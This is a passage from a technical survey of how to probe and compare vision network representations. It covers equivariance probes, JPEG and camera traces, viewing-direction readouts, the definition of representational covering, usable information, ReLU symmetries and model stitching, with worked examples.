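Exactly invariant features cannot reveal θ, because they are the same for every θ. But a probe can succeed without equivariance. Suppose a layer records two features of a greyscale image: the average brightness and the share of pixels brighter than 200. Image A has the pixel values 220, 180, 0 and 0, and image B has 220, 100, 40 and 40. Both have an average of 100 and a share of 25 per cent, so their features are identical. Adding 30 to every pixel raises both averages to 130, but the share rises to 50 per cent for A and stays at 25 per cent for B. No map can turn identical inputs into different outputs, so the layer is not equivariant to brightening, even though a probe can read the brightness directly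 from the first feature.

A probe can also fail to detect a transformation when the features are equivariant to it. A left-right flip reorders HOG features exactly, but a photograph of a cat facing left may be an original or a mirrored photograph of a cat facing right. If every photograph and its mirror image are equally common, flipped and unflipped images have the same distribution of features, and no probe can do better than guessing. Whether a probe can detect a transformation therefore depends on the collection of images as well as on φ.

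Giving the probe the features from before and after the change removes this ambiguity. To test rotation, Qiu and colleagues combined the features of a handwritten character with those of its rotated copy and trained a linear classifier to choose among nine angles from 10 to 90 degrees. The classifier was right 93.3 per cent of the time for DINOv2, 83.3 for the Qwen2.5-VL encoder, 83.1 for CLIP and 78.3 for SigLIP. Guessing would be right 11.1 per cent of the time. DINOv2's features also changed most under rotation in their earlier comparison, which may have made the angle easier to read.

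### Traces of compression and cameras

Some differences between photographs are almost invisible to people, such as the amount of JPEG compression or the make of the camera. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić et al., 2025) looked for traces of these differences in 47 networks of three types. Supervised networks learned from ImageNet labels, self-supervised ones such as DINOv2 learned without labels, and vision-language ones such as CLIP learned to match images with captions.

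Ramos and colleagues gave each training image a random processing setting and trained a linear classifier to recognise the setting from the features. There were six settings for JPEG compression, three each for sharpening and resizing, and four for the interpolation method used in resizing. Because the settings were random, an image's subject could not help the classifier. Vision-language networks did best, with accuracies above 80 per cent for compression, sharpening and resizing on ImageNet. Many supervised networks, mostly ConvNeXts, also scored high, while self-supervised networks generally did worst. Interpolation was the hardest to recognise, but the best networks scored well above the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

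Researchers cannot randomly assign a camera to an existing photograph, so Ramos and colleagues collected 356,459 Flickr photographs with camera data stored in their files. In such a collection, a network can predict the camera from the subject, because people use different lenses to photograph birds and kitchens. To limit this, they covered the central 95 per cent of each image, which left too little for the networks to recognise ImageNet categories. They also ensured that no photographer appeared in both the training and the test set.

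Random guessing among the nine manufacturers would be correct 11.1 per cent of the time. Every vision-language network exceeded 20 per cent, and some exceeded 30. Some supervised networks stayed below 20, and no self-supervised network passed 30. Accuracy was higher without the mask, presumably because the subject of the photograph then provided clues. The masked results are better evidence of camera traces, but they probably understate the traces because the mask also hides most of the pixels that carry them.

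### Effects on recognition and retrieval

To see whether compression affects recognition, Ramos and colleagues classified each test image by the labels of its nearest neighbours in feature space. In one condition, training images from the correct category had the same compression as the test image and all others had a different one. In another, training images from the wrong categories had the matching compression. For the most sensitive networks, accuracy differed considerably between the two conditions, so images with the same compression were closer together in feature space. JPEG compression had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing, while interpolation mostly had no significant effect.

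These conditions are extreme because they require a separate training set for every test image. When all training images had the same compression and the test image had a different one, accuracy was typically only slightly below the baseline. An ordinary robustness test would use this second setup, so it would miss most of the effect.

Ramos and colleagues tested the effect of camera type with 730 pairs of photographs, each showing the same scene taken with a smartphone and with another, usually older, digital camera. Each network was given one photograph and had to find its partner among photographs of other scenes. All the networks did worse when the wrong photographs came from the same type of camera as the given photograph. One network's success rate fell from nearly 100 per cent to below 85. This is stronger evidence than the Flickr photographs provide, because both cameras recorded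 the same scene from the same angle.

### Why networks learn these traces

Self-supervised networks usually train on heavily altered images, which may make their features less sensitive to traces of processing and of the camera. Ramos and colleagues tested this by training a CLIP-style network with and without random colour changes, greyscale conversion and blurring. These alterations made processing much harder to read from the features, and camera data somewhat harder. Heavy alterations cannot be the whole explanation, because SigLIP encodes less about JPEG compression than some other vision-language networks, although none of them trains on such heavily altered images.

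A follow-up paper, *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026), argues that networks learn the traces because the traces help predict the training labels. For example, in a large collection of captioned web images, pictures of football tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, so detecting signs of a long lens can help a network predict the caption.

To test this, they assigned each ImageNet category one of 22 JPEG settings, then recompressed a chosen share of its images with that setting and the rest with random settings. As the share grew, compression became easier to read from the features of a ResNet-50 trained on these images, and so did resizing, camera make and aperture. Compression also interfered more with recognition. When the correlation between category and setting was strong, accuracy fell on ordinary test images but rose on test images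 with the same correlation, as one would expect if the network relied on compression.

When compression was independent of category, a linear probe could barely detect it. This control shows that a probe does not succeed merely because a layer has 2,048 features. But random recompression gives every category images of all quality levels, which may have taught the network to ignore compression, much as augmentation does. The result therefore doesn't show that a network learns nothing about compression when it is uncorrelated with category.

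Stojnić and colleagues trained networks on three sets of 6.4 million captioned images that differed in how strongly camera data correlated with subject matter. Stronger correlations made camera differences interfere more with retrieval, but had a less clear effect on how well a probe could read the camera data. A probe's accuracy is therefore an unreliable guide to how much a trace affects similarity.

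### Colour and brightness

*Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?* (Ehab, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues, 2026) uses distances between features instead of a trained probe. The colours that people cannot tell apart from a given colour form roughly an ellipse around it in a standard colour diagram. The researchers tested 50 encoders with plain patches of colour. For each reference colour, they sampled 250 colours inside the human ellipse and 250 in a ring around it, then selected the 250 whose features were closest to those of the reference. To measure how well the selected colours matched those inside the ellipse, they divided the number of colours in both sets by the number in at least one.

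The best encoder scored about 0.22, and Ehab and colleagues conclude that none comes close to human thresholds. But under this procedure, picking 250 of the 500 colours at random would put about 125 inside the ellipse, for a score of 125/375 = 0.33. The best encoder put only about 90 inside, so it did worse than chance. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's similarity maps, many of which partly follow the direction of the human ellipses. The actual calculation may have differed from the published description, so the absolute scores are hard to interpret.

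The ranking may be more informative. Self-supervised encoders generally scored highest, while those trained with language were at both the top and the bottom. VGG16, from 2014, was competitive with much larger modern encoders. Even a correct score would not show whether a trained probe could distinguish the colours, since a probe can sometimes separate features that are only a small distance apart.

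Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, examined the path that features take as a colour change grows. They used V-JEPA2-G, a network that learns from video by predicting the features of hidden parts. For a sequence of feature vectors z₀, z₁, …, z_m, they define

straightness = ‖z_m − z₀‖ / (‖z₁ − z₀‖ + … + ‖z_m − z_{m−1}‖).

A straight path scores 1 and a path that returns to its starting point scores 0. In the final layer, darkening the video in three steps gave 0.907, rotating all hues by 15, 45 and 90 degrees gave 0.692, and recolouring selected parts of the scene gave 0.553.

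The hue path bends much more than the circularity of hue requires. A perfect quarter circle sampled at the same angles would score 0.92, and even the brightness path is about that bent. Hristov and colleagues label this analysis exploratory. It covers 38 scenes, and there is no obvious way to match the size of a brightness change to that of a hue change.

The same study shows that a transformation can be easy to read from the features even when its effect on them is hard to predict. A linear probe distinguished unaltered, hue-rotated, darkened and recoloured videos with 97.7 per cent accuracy. At that layer, the hue rotation moved the features by only 26 per cent of the typical distance between unrelated videos. But moving every video's features along one shared straight line predicted the effect of hue rotation poorly, with a relative error of 0.798 on new scenes. A shared curve reduced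 the error only to 0.747. Hristov and colleagues did not fit an equivariance map, which could do better because it can use the features of each video.

### What else a probe might be reading

Hristov and colleagues tested the probe for colour changes on scenes that were absent from its training data. They kept all versions of a scene together in either the training set or the test set, because otherwise a probe could learn how particular scenes look. They also trained a probe on simple pixel statistics, such as colour histograms. It reached 79.1 per cent accuracy, so most of the network probe's accuracy can be achieved without a network.

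The experimenter's own software can introduce cues to a transformation, even in held-out scenes. JPEG compression divides an image into square blocks, so rotating a compressed photograph also rotates the faint grid of block edges. *Image Rotation Angle Estimation* (2026) tested whether networks trained to estimate rotation use this grid. Two conventionally trained networks were 23 and 29 percentage points more accurate when the test photographs had a rotated grid. For networks retrained on images with a fresh, upright grid on top, the effect was between −1.3 and +0.6 points. When the grid and the picture indicated different angles, at most 6 per cent of predictions followed the grid in most of the retrained networks. Probes for artificial rotations of photographs need similar checks, because high accuracy could come from the grid alone.

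A powerful probe could compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the features. For this reason, *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) relies on linear probes. Nonlinear probes were more accurate in its preliminary tests but led to the same conclusions.

Even a linear probe may succeed on a network that has learned nothing about the quantity being probed. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, point out that with enough random nonlinear features, some weighted sum of them will approximate almost any smooth quantity. In a simulation, they turned pairs of numbers into complicated inputs and passed these through an untrained network. With about 100 features, a linear probe recovered the original numbers almost perfectly, as it did from a trained network.

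To distinguish the two networks, Kutluozen and colleagues also ran the regression in reverse and predicted the features from the numbers:

R²_rev = 1 − (squared error of the predicted features) / (total variance of the features).

Suppose a layer has 1,000 independent features of equal variance, and one of them is brightness. A probe can recover brightness perfectly from the features, but brightness predicts only one of the 1,000 features, so R²_rev = 0.001. In the simulation with 1,024 features, R²_rev was about 0.2 for the untrained network, 0.78 for trained networks, and 0.99 for networks trained with a penalty on large weights. Six pretrained vision transformers had more of this structure than random features would, but far less than the best trained network in the simulation.

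The reverse test measures how much of a representation's variance a property explains, so a property can be present and still score low. Even a trace with a low score can do harm. The JPEG setting, for example, can change which images are nearest neighbours without explaining most of the variance. The score can also be low when the features encode a property faithfully but along a curve.

### Viewing direction in eight models

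A change in camera position is harder to study because it changes many visible cues at once. In *Beyond the Training Cameras*, Peize Ding (2026) removed the most obvious cue from rendered scenes of a red and a blue sphere on a chequered floor. As the camera moves around the spheres, the renderer adjusts the camera's aim and zoom to keep both spheres' centres at the same two pixels. The viewing direction α then affects only perspective, shading, shadows, apparent size and the look of the floor.

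Ding tested eight frozen models: four that generate images by gradually removing noise, two self-supervised encoders and two trained with captions. For each view, he took the difference between the features at the two spheres and subtracted its average over the camera path. He then fitted one matrix W for all scenes:

centred feature difference ≈ W (cos α, sin α)ᵀ.

Using the cosine and sine of α places 359 degrees next to 1 degree. The two columns of W are directions in feature space that span a plane, and the features trace a circle in that plane as the camera goes around. Like the reverse test, this method predicts features from the property, so it is a stricter test than a probe that only has to recover α. A separate linear readout estimated α from a single image.

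He fitted the readouts on circular camera paths and tested them on new scenes with elliptical paths. Some of the new camera positions were close to those used in fitting, while others were far outside that range. For comparison, he trained a small neural network on measurements of the spheres and their shadows, such as their areas and positions.

| Source of the estimate | Variance explained by the shared plane | Average error near the fitted positions | Average error far from them |
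|---|---|---|---|
| PixArt-α | 71% | 4.5° | 6.5° |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 87% | 6.5° | 22.3° |
| DiT-XL/2 | 68% | 4.4° | 8.3° |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 52% | 2.1° | 7.7° |
| DINOv2 | 69% | 2.6° | 6.8° |
| MAE | 53% | 2.1° | 6.2° |
| CLIP | 54% | 2.6° | 8.0° |
| SigLIP | 41% | 3.0° | 7.5° |
| Measured spheres and shadows | – | 2.4° | 63.4° |

Near the fitted positions, simple measurements of a few visible sizes and shadows work as well as any model, even on new scenes. Far from those positions, the measurements fail, while seven of the eight readouts remain accurate to within about 8 degrees. The distant positions are therefore needed to tell whether the probes read more than those sizes and shadows. However, only the probe is extrapolating, since the models may well have seen similar viewpoints in training.

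A strong plane doesn't guarantee extrapolation. Stable Diffusion 3 has the strongest plane but the least accurate readout at distant positions, although Ding measured the two at different layers. Replacing spheres with cylinders raised the error at distant positions to 68 degrees for PixArt-α and 55 degrees for DINOv2. The visible top of a cylinder changes with camera height, and all the distant positions also combined directions with unfamiliar heights, so the experiment can't separate the effects of direction and height.

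No model had a plane shared by all scenes of scanned household objects. Each pair of objects still had its own plane, but this is weak evidence because almost any feature that varies smoothly around a circle has a component proportional to cos α or sin α. The results for spheres are more convincing because one plane fits scenes with different sizes, distances and lighting angles. However, image cues that vary with α in the same way in every scene would also produce a shared plane, so the results don't show that the models represent direction as an abstract quantity.

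### Encoded but not necessarily used

A network may not use information that a probe can read. Qiu and colleagues found that a linear classifier could read rotation angles from the encoders, but complete vision-language models could not reliably recognise rotated characters. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 50.7 per cent on handwritten characters, and Idefics2, which uses a SigLIP encoder, scored 53.6. This suggests that these models make poor use of what their encoders provide, although the comparison somewhat favours the classifier, which they trained specifically to name angles.

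A more direct test of whether information in the features is used is to change the part that the probe reads and measure the effect. Stojnić and colleagues added a linear layer after several pretrained encoders and trained it to make JPEG settings unreadable while keeping the features close to the originals. Compression then interfered less with recognition, which supports the idea that the trace of compression had affected the distances between images. The evidence is not conclusive, because the training also directly pushed apart the features of images with the same compression.

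Ding intervened inside the text-to-image model PixArt-α. At the seventh of its 28 blocks of layers, he replaced the position of each sphere's features in the plane with the average position, so that it no longer depended on the viewing direction. The error in reading α rose from 6.7 to 36.6 degrees one block later, and from 7.1 to 13.1 degrees in the last block. As a control, he removed six other directions in feature space with at least as much variance. This disturbed the model's output almost four times as much but raised the error one block later to only 8.8 degrees. Later blocks therefore get much, but not all, of their information about the viewing direction from the plane.

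But editing the plane did not turn the camera. Ding encoded rendered images into the model's noise, then regenerated them while forcing the plane to indicate a direction 90 or 180 degrees away. In the eight images that the model reproduced faithfully without editing, the viewpoint moved by at most about 7 degrees. The material of the spheres, the shadows and the texture of the floor changed instead.

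He also changed the image itself, step by step, until the readout indicated the desired direction, but the spheres only changed colour, and stronger edits damaged the scene. The readout uses only features at the spheres, which occupy 5 per cent of the model's internal image but received 42 per cent of the total adjustment. Most of the perspective is in the floor and background, where the adjustment was spread too thinly to alter it.

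## What it means for two representations to be equivalent

A probe predicts one quantity, such as a JPEG setting, from a layer's features. Lenc and Vedaldi say that one representation covers another when a map predicts every feature of the second from the first. To make the allowed maps explicit, we say that a representation φ covers a representation φ′ under a family of maps F if F contains a map E such that φ′(x) = E φ(x) for every image x. The two are equivalent under F if each covers the other.

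### Covering runs one way

Covering is reflexive, because the identity map predicts φ from itself. It is also transitive, because if E predicts φ′ from φ and E′ predicts φ″ from φ′, then applying E and then E′ predicts φ″ from φ. These arguments assume that the family of maps contains the identity and every composition of its members. Linear maps meet this condition, but those limited to five coefficients per output, like the ones that worked best for HOG, do not, because composing two of them can require 25.

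One representation can cover another without being covered by it. A network computes its fifth layer from its fourth, so the fourth layer covers the fifth under any family of maps that includes this computation. If two images have different features in the fourth layer but the same features in the fifth, no map can recover the fourth layer from the fifth, so the fifth does not cover the fourth.

Measured covering is only approximate, so transitivity can fail. Let a and b be uncorrelated features with equal variance. Consider six representations, each with the single feature a cos θ + b sin θ, where θ goes from 0 to 90 degrees in steps of 18. Each explains about 90 per cent of the variance of the next. But the first is a and the last is b, so neither explains any of the other's variance. Even if each representation in a sequence scores well against the next, the first and last may therefore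 not be equivalent.

### One pair, several verdicts

Whether two representations are equivalent depends on which maps between them are allowed. Suppose the first representation has two features, a and b, which vary independently and take both positive and negative values.

| Second representation | Strictest family that makes them equivalent | Why a stricter family fails |
|---|---|---|
| (b, a) | permutations | the features are in different places |
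| ((a + b)/√2, (a − b)/√2) | orthogonal maps | neither new feature is a copy of an old one |
| (3a, b) | invertible linear maps | distances between images change |
| (a, b + a²) | one-to-one maps | no weighted sum of a and b gives a² |
| (a, \|b\|) | none | b and −b give the same features |

The fourth pair shows that a one-to-one map need not preserve which groups of images a linear classifier can separate. A linear classifier on (a, b + a²) can separate the images for which b + a² exceeds 1 from the rest, but one on (a, b) cannot, because the boundary between the two groups is curved in those coordinates.

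Allowing a larger family of maps never makes two representations look less alike, because the larger family includes the best map from the smaller one. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) illustrates this with 12,459 comparisons between layers of 58 networks. The score for each comparison is the share of one layer's variance that a map from the other explains, taken in whichever direction gives the lower figure. In every comparison, general linear maps with an added constant scored highest, followed by orthogonal maps with uniform scaling and then orthogonal maps alone.

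### Information that a predictor can use

Information theory seems to offer a standard that avoids choosing a family. No computation on a representation Z can increase its mutual information I(Y; Z) with a label Y, a rule called the data processing inequality. If φ is one-to-one, computing φ(X) from the image X cannot add information about the label, and neither can recovering X from φ(X). Hence

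I(Y; φ(X)) = I(Y; X).

Raw pixels, encrypted pixels and the features of a trained network therefore provide the same Shannon information about every label, if the network maps pixels to features one-to-one.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, count only the information that a stated family V of predictors can extract. Each predictor f receives features z and assigns a probability f[z](y) to each label y. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average loss that the family can reach:

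H_V(Y | Z) = the lowest value, over all f in V, of the average of −log f[z](y).

Usable information is the reduction in this loss compared with predicting without any features, which the symbol ∅ denotes:

I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | Z).

Xu and colleagues require the family to include predictors that ignore their input. Usable information is then never negative, because a predictor can disregard unhelpful features.

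Suppose a and b are independent, and each equals 1 or −1 with equal probability. The representations (a, b) and (a, ab) correspond one-to-one, because multiplying a by ab gives b. Let V contain the logistic predictors, which convert a weighted sum of the features into a probability.

| Label to predict | Usable information in (a, b) | Usable information in (a, ab) |
|---|---|---|
| The sign of a | 1 bit | 1 bit |
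| The sign of b | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Whether a and b are equal | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The Shannon information is 1 bit in all six cases. Multiplying a by b therefore creates usable information about whether they are equal, but no Shannon information. Xu and colleagues argue that feature learning is useful for the same reason. The pixels already contain much information about the label, but a simple predictor cannot extract it until the network has transformed them.

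Usable information equals Shannon information when V contains every possible predictor. When V contains only linear predictors that output a Gaussian with fixed variance, it equals R² multiplied by the total variance of the target, up to a choice of units.

When only usable information counts, one representation may cover another without being covered by it, even if the two correspond one to one. For example, anyone with the public key can encrypt a picture with RSA, a standard encryption scheme, but no known efficient method recovers the picture without the private key. If V contains only efficient computations, the pictures therefore cover their encrypted versions, but as far as anyone knows, the encrypted versions do not cover the pictures.

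### Exact fits to random numbers

Restricting a test to linear maps is not enough to make it meaningful. Suppose X is a table of features with one row for each of n images, and it has n linearly independent columns.

1. These columns span the space of all lists of n numbers.
2. Any target y is such a list, so some weights w give Xw = y exactly.

The argument holds even if the target consists of random numbers. Applying it to every feature of a second representation gives a matrix E that predicts all of them without error, so the first representation linearly covers any other on these n images.

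If the regression can also add a constant, n − 1 independent features are enough, apart from the constant itself. The three images used earlier to compute CKA by hand have two features each: A (3, 4), B (1, 4) and C (2, 1). Assign them the arbitrary numbers 9, 1 and 2. The rule

prediction = 4 × first feature + second feature − 7

gives 12 + 4 − 7 = 9 for A, 4 + 4 − 7 = 1 for B and 8 + 1 − 7 = 2 for C. The fit is perfect, but it tells us nothing about a fourth image. For an image with features (2, 3) the rule predicts 4, whatever number someone has assigned to it.

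The theorem of Kornblith and colleagues about wide layers, mentioned earlier, has a similarly short proof. Let X and Y be tables with n rows and p columns, both of rank n, and let s be a score that does not change when an invertible matrix multiplies its first argument. Then s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z) for every third table Z. To prove it, add p − n rows to X and to Y so that both become invertible square matrices X′ and Y′. The matrix A = X′⁻¹Y′ is invertible and satisfies XA = Y, so

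s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z).

Kornblith and colleagues note that some layers have more features than the training set has images, so a meaningful comparison of those layers would need more images than the training set contains.

The problem grows gradually as the number of features approaches n. On average, p independent features explain a share p/(n − 1) of the variance of a random target. With 1,000 features and 5,000 images, a linear map explains about 20 per cent of pure noise on the images used to fit it. Experimenters can detect such a fit by testing the map on new images, or by comparing it with a baseline map fitted after shuffling which features belong to which image.

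Limiting the size of the weights also helps, because an exact fit to noise often needs large ones. Xu and colleagues derive a guarantee for linear predictors with bounded weights. If all feature and target vectors have length at most 1, and the combined size of the weights and the added constant is at most 1, the estimate from N images is within about 31.5/√N of the true usable information, with a probability of at least 90 per cent. This bound does not depend on the number of features, but it is loose. Guaranteeing an error below 0.1 takes about 100,000 images, even though the usable information cannot exceed 0.5 under these conditions.

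### Large differences and important differences

A map that works on new images may still miss information that a network uses. Suppose a layer has two independent features, a with variance 100 and b with variance 1, and a classifier uses only the sign of b. If another representation keeps a but replaces b with noise, a linear map from it explains 99 per cent of the layer's variance, but the classifier performs at chance. If the representation instead keeps b and replaces a with noise, the map explains only 1 per cent of the variance, even though the classifier works perfectly.

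CCA does not solve this problem. In each case one of the two correlations is 1 and the other is 0, so both alternatives score 0.5. Kornblith and colleagues object to scoring them equally, because distances between features, which depend mainly on the directions of large variation, have proved useful for other tasks, such as transferring the style of one picture to another. This is a good reason to give those directions more weight in a general description of a layer, but it does not show that a particular classifier does not need the other directions. In the AlexNet experiments with vertical flips, a smaller feature error could go with worse classification.

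### Networks with the same outputs and different features

The variance of a feature is partly arbitrary. Because ReLU(3z) = 3 ReLU(z), tripling a hidden feature's incoming weights and added constant triples the feature, and dividing its outgoing weights by three then keeps the network's output the same. In the worked example of CKA, this change to the first feature lowered the score from 1 to 0.6.

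Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, determine which changes of this kind an activation function σ permits. An invertible matrix A qualifies if some invertible matrix B satisfies

σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for every vector z.

The network can then apply A before the activation, and the next layer can cancel the result by multiplying its weights by B⁻¹.

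| Activation function | What A may do | What B then does |
|---|---|---|
| None | any invertible linear map | the same |
| Sigmoid, which squeezes numbers between 0 and 1 | reorder the features | the same |
| ReLU | reorder them and multiply each by a positive number | the same |
| Power zᵈ, with d above 1 | reorder them and multiply each by a non-zero number | reorders them and multiplies each by the dth power of that number |
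| Gaussian bump, which depends only on z² | reorder them and change signs | only reorders them |

The ReLU family lies outside the usual sequence of nested families. It contains stretches that no orthogonal map can produce, but excludes most rotations.

Godfrey and colleagues tested the difference on a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten categories. They changed the features entering one ReLU layer by applying either a random member of the ReLU family or a random rotation, then froze the network up to that point and retrained the rest. Accuracy recovered much better after a change from the ReLU family, because the later layers could undo it exactly. After a rotation, ReLU discards different information, which no later matrix can restore for all inputs.

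Klabunde and colleagues note that scaling every feature to the same length, and then allowing Procrustes only to reorder the features, ignores exactly the changes that ReLU permits. With this restriction, Godfrey and colleagues found a similarity of 0.62 between independently trained copies of the small network at the third layer, compared with 0.77 when they allowed any orthogonal map. At the tenth layer, the scores were 0.44 and 0.51. The copies therefore differ by more than the built-in symmetries of ReLU networks, although part of the gap between the two scores reflects the greater freedom of orthogonal maps.

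These symmetries leave the function unchanged, but training still favours some of the equivalent versions over others. Godfrey and colleagues note that weight decay, a common penalty on the squared weights, reduces the freedom to rescale. For example, a hidden feature with one incoming weight of 6, one outgoing weight of 1 and no added constant has a penalty of 36 + 1 = 37. Setting both weights to √6 gives the same function with a penalty of 12, so training favours the second version. Residual connections, which add the output of an earlier layer to that of a later one, restrict the symmetries further because both layers must undergo the same change for the sum to match.

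A wider freedom exists after the activation, where the next layer's weights can cancel any invertible matrix, as noted earlier. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, applies such a matrix D to a layer's finished features. Physicists call such a choice of coordinates, which has no effect on the outcome, a gauge. The altered features need not be possible outputs of a ReLU layer, since D can make them negative, so this construction in effect adds an extra linear step to the network. The cosine similarity between two feature vectors u and v becomes

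uᵀGv / √(uᵀGu · vᵀGv), with G = DᵀD.

It stays the same for all vectors only if D is orthogonal, up to a uniform scaling.

Cain tried this on a small network for handwritten digits and a convolutional network for CIFAR-10. All predictions stayed the same, but the cosine similarity between two images changed by 0.13 on average in the first network and by 0.05 in the second. Cain also compared each image's ten nearest neighbours before and after the change. The number of images on both lists, divided by the number on at least one, was 0.72 for both networks. If two lists of ten share m images, this measure is m/(20 − m), so 0.72 corresponds to about 8.4 shared neighbours. About 16 per cent of the neighbours therefore changed, not the roughly 28 per cent that Cain infers for the first network.

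Cain recommends either using quantities that no invertible D changes or fixing the coordinates by a stated rule, such as whitening, which rescales the features so that every direction has the same variance. But whitening has the exact-fit problem. Once n centred images have n − 1 independent features, whitening places all of them at equal distances from one another. The three images A, B and C become the corners of an equilateral triangle, and so would any other three images whose two features are independent after centring. Cain also presents CKA as an approximation to a gauge-invariant quantity, although stretching a single feature can change CKA considerably.

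The experiments show that a network's function does not determine its cosine similarities. But Cain inserted the matrices by hand, so the similarities in trained networks may still be meaningful. Kornblith and colleagues' argument that training favours certain directions also still applies.

### The choice of images

The definition of covering requires one map that works for every image, but an experiment tests only a sample. Suppose one representation records the brightness at each position and another also records the hue. The two are equivalent on black-and-white photographs, where the hue is constant, but the first does not cover the second on colour photographs.

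Correlations in the sample have a similar effect. If cows always stand on grass in a collection, and grass never appears without a cow, then a feature that detects cows perfectly predicts a feature that detects grass. Testing the map on new images from the same collection does not reveal the problem, because they have the same correlation, but testing it on a few photographs of cows on a beach would. Usable information depends on the choice of images by definition, since it averages the loss over a stated distribution of images and labels.

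Bagheri (2026), in *Neural Interoperability Protocols*, proposes stating the scope of a compatibility claim before anyone trains the networks. A published specification would define what the exchanged features must mean, which feature vectors are valid and what the receiving network must be able to compute from them. Full compatibility requires the right result for every valid vector and every permitted computation. Experiments can test only some of these, so Bagheri claims compatibility only under the tested conditions. Nobody can list all valid photographs, so a claim that two image representations are equivalent should at least name the collection of photographs used to test it.

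### Equivalence for a task

Almudévar and Ortega make equivalence relative to a task. They call representations Z₁ and Z₂ functionally similar for a label Y if

I(Y; Z₂ | Z₁) = 0 and I(Y; Z₁ | Z₂) = 0.

The first quantity is the number of bits that Z₂ adds about the label when Z₁ is already available, and the second is the number that Z₁ adds when Z₂ is already available. If one network retains traces of JPEG compression and another discards them, the two can be functionally similar for object categories but not for compression settings. Similarity for a detailed label implies similarity for any coarser label that follows from it, so networks that are equivalent for identifying dog and cat breeds are also equivalent for telling dogs from cats. The strictest comparison uses the whole image as the label.

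Stitching connects this definition with an experiment. Let h₂ be the part of the second network that turns Z₂ into label probabilities, and let s be a stitching map that converts Z₁ into input for h₂. Stitching is perfect if h₂(s(Z₁)) has the same average loss as h₂(Z₂). Almudévar and Ortega conclude that two representations are functionally similar if and only if perfect stitching maps exist in both directions. Both are needed because one representation can cover another without being covered by it.

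The proof assumes that h₂ is Bayes-optimal, meaning that it outputs the true probability of each label given Z₂. The reverse direction needs the same assumption for the first network. The proof also assumes that the stitching maps can approximate any function, and it uses the exact average loss over all images instead of an estimate from a sample. At best, a trained network with a linear stitching map meets these conditions approximately.

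Under these assumptions, functional similarity requires a stitching map in each direction that does at least as well as the original features. The argument for the converse is invalid in general. Almudévar and Ortega infer that neither representation adds information about the label to the other because both leave equally low uncertainty about it. Suppose half of the images show cats and half show dogs. One network records only a cue from the ears and the other only a cue from the fur. Each cue indicates the right animal in 90 per cent of images, and their errors are independent. Either network can use the other's cue in place of its own without loss, so stitching succeeds in both directions. But one cue leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the animal, while both together leave 0.26, so each adds 0.21 bits to the other. The inference is valid in some special cases, such as when each representation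 determines the label completely or when one is a function of the other.

Almudévar and Ortega also give a version for a fixed h₂ and a limited family of stitching maps:

I_V(Z₂ → Y | Z₁) = max(0, best stitched loss − original loss).

The predictors in this V may use Z₂ through h₂ or Z₁ through a stitching map, but they cannot combine the two. The result is therefore zero in both directions for the ears and the fur. The formula measures how well one representation can replace the other in a given network. Being replaceable in this sense is a weaker condition than containing the same information about the label.

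For a practical score, they divide the stitched network's accuracy by the original network's in each direction and take the lower result. If stitching keeps 98 per cent of the accuracy in one direction and 60 per cent in the other, the score is 0.60. They tried this with CIFAR-100, whose 100 categories form 20 broader groups. With the same frozen features, the scores for the groups were almost always at least as high as those for the individual categories, as expected from the argument about coarser labels.

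## Testing equivalence by stitching two networks together

Lenc and Vedaldi test equivalence by replacing the first layers of one network with those of another and checking whether the result still classifies images correctly. The experiment has five steps:

1. Cut both networks at a chosen layer. The first network splits into early layers φ and later layers ψ, the second into φ′ and ψ′.
2. Freeze every weight in both networks.
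3. Pass the features φ(x) through a small map E into ψ′, so that the stitched network computes ψ′(Eφ(x)).
4. Train only E.
5. Compare the stitched network's accuracy on new images with that of the original networks.

The network that supplies φ is the front model, and the one that supplies ψ′ is the end model. If the stitched network is as accurate as the end model, φ covers φ′ for the task. Swapping the roles tests whether φ′ covers φ.

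In convolutional networks, E is usually a 1×1 convolution, which multiplies the channels at every grid position by the same matrix and adds a constant to each result. Between two layers of 384 channels, it has 384 × 384 + 384 = 147,840 coefficients, far fewer than an unrestricted linear map would have. In a vision transformer, one matrix acts on each patch vector in the same way. If the two grids differ in size, the experimenter must also resize the features. Lenc and Vedaldi copy the nearest value when shrinking a grid and interpolate when enlarging it.

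A 1×1 convolution can mix channels but cannot move information between positions. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, consider this restriction an advantage. Scrambling the grid positions is an orthogonal map, so it leaves CKA unchanged, but it destroys the spatial layout that later convolutional layers need. When Bansal et al. stitched two ResNet-18s trained from different random initializations, the error was about the same for filter widths from 1 to 9.

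Bansal and colleagues report the stitching penalty, which is the stitched network's error minus the end model's error. A negative penalty means the new front layers work better than the ones they replaced. Others divide the stitched network's accuracy by the end model's. Athanasiadis and colleagues instead measure how well the two networks' predictions agree on each image, because two classifiers that are each right on 90 per cent of images can still disagree on 20 per cent of them.

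### Two ways to train the map

Task-loss matching trains E to make the stitched network give the right labels:

minimise the average of ℓ(y, ψ′(Eφ(x))).

Here y is the correct label and ℓ is the classification loss. Direct matching ignores the labels and trains E to reproduce the end model's own features:

minimise the average of ‖Eφ(x) − φ′(x)‖².

The names come from *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021). For a 1×1 convolution, direct matching is a least-squares problem in which every position of every image supplies one row of data. With a 13 × 13 grid, 500 images give 84,500 rows for 384 channels. The convolution can no longer fit random numbers exactly with that many rows, although neighbouring positions resemble each other and so provide less evidence than independent rows would.

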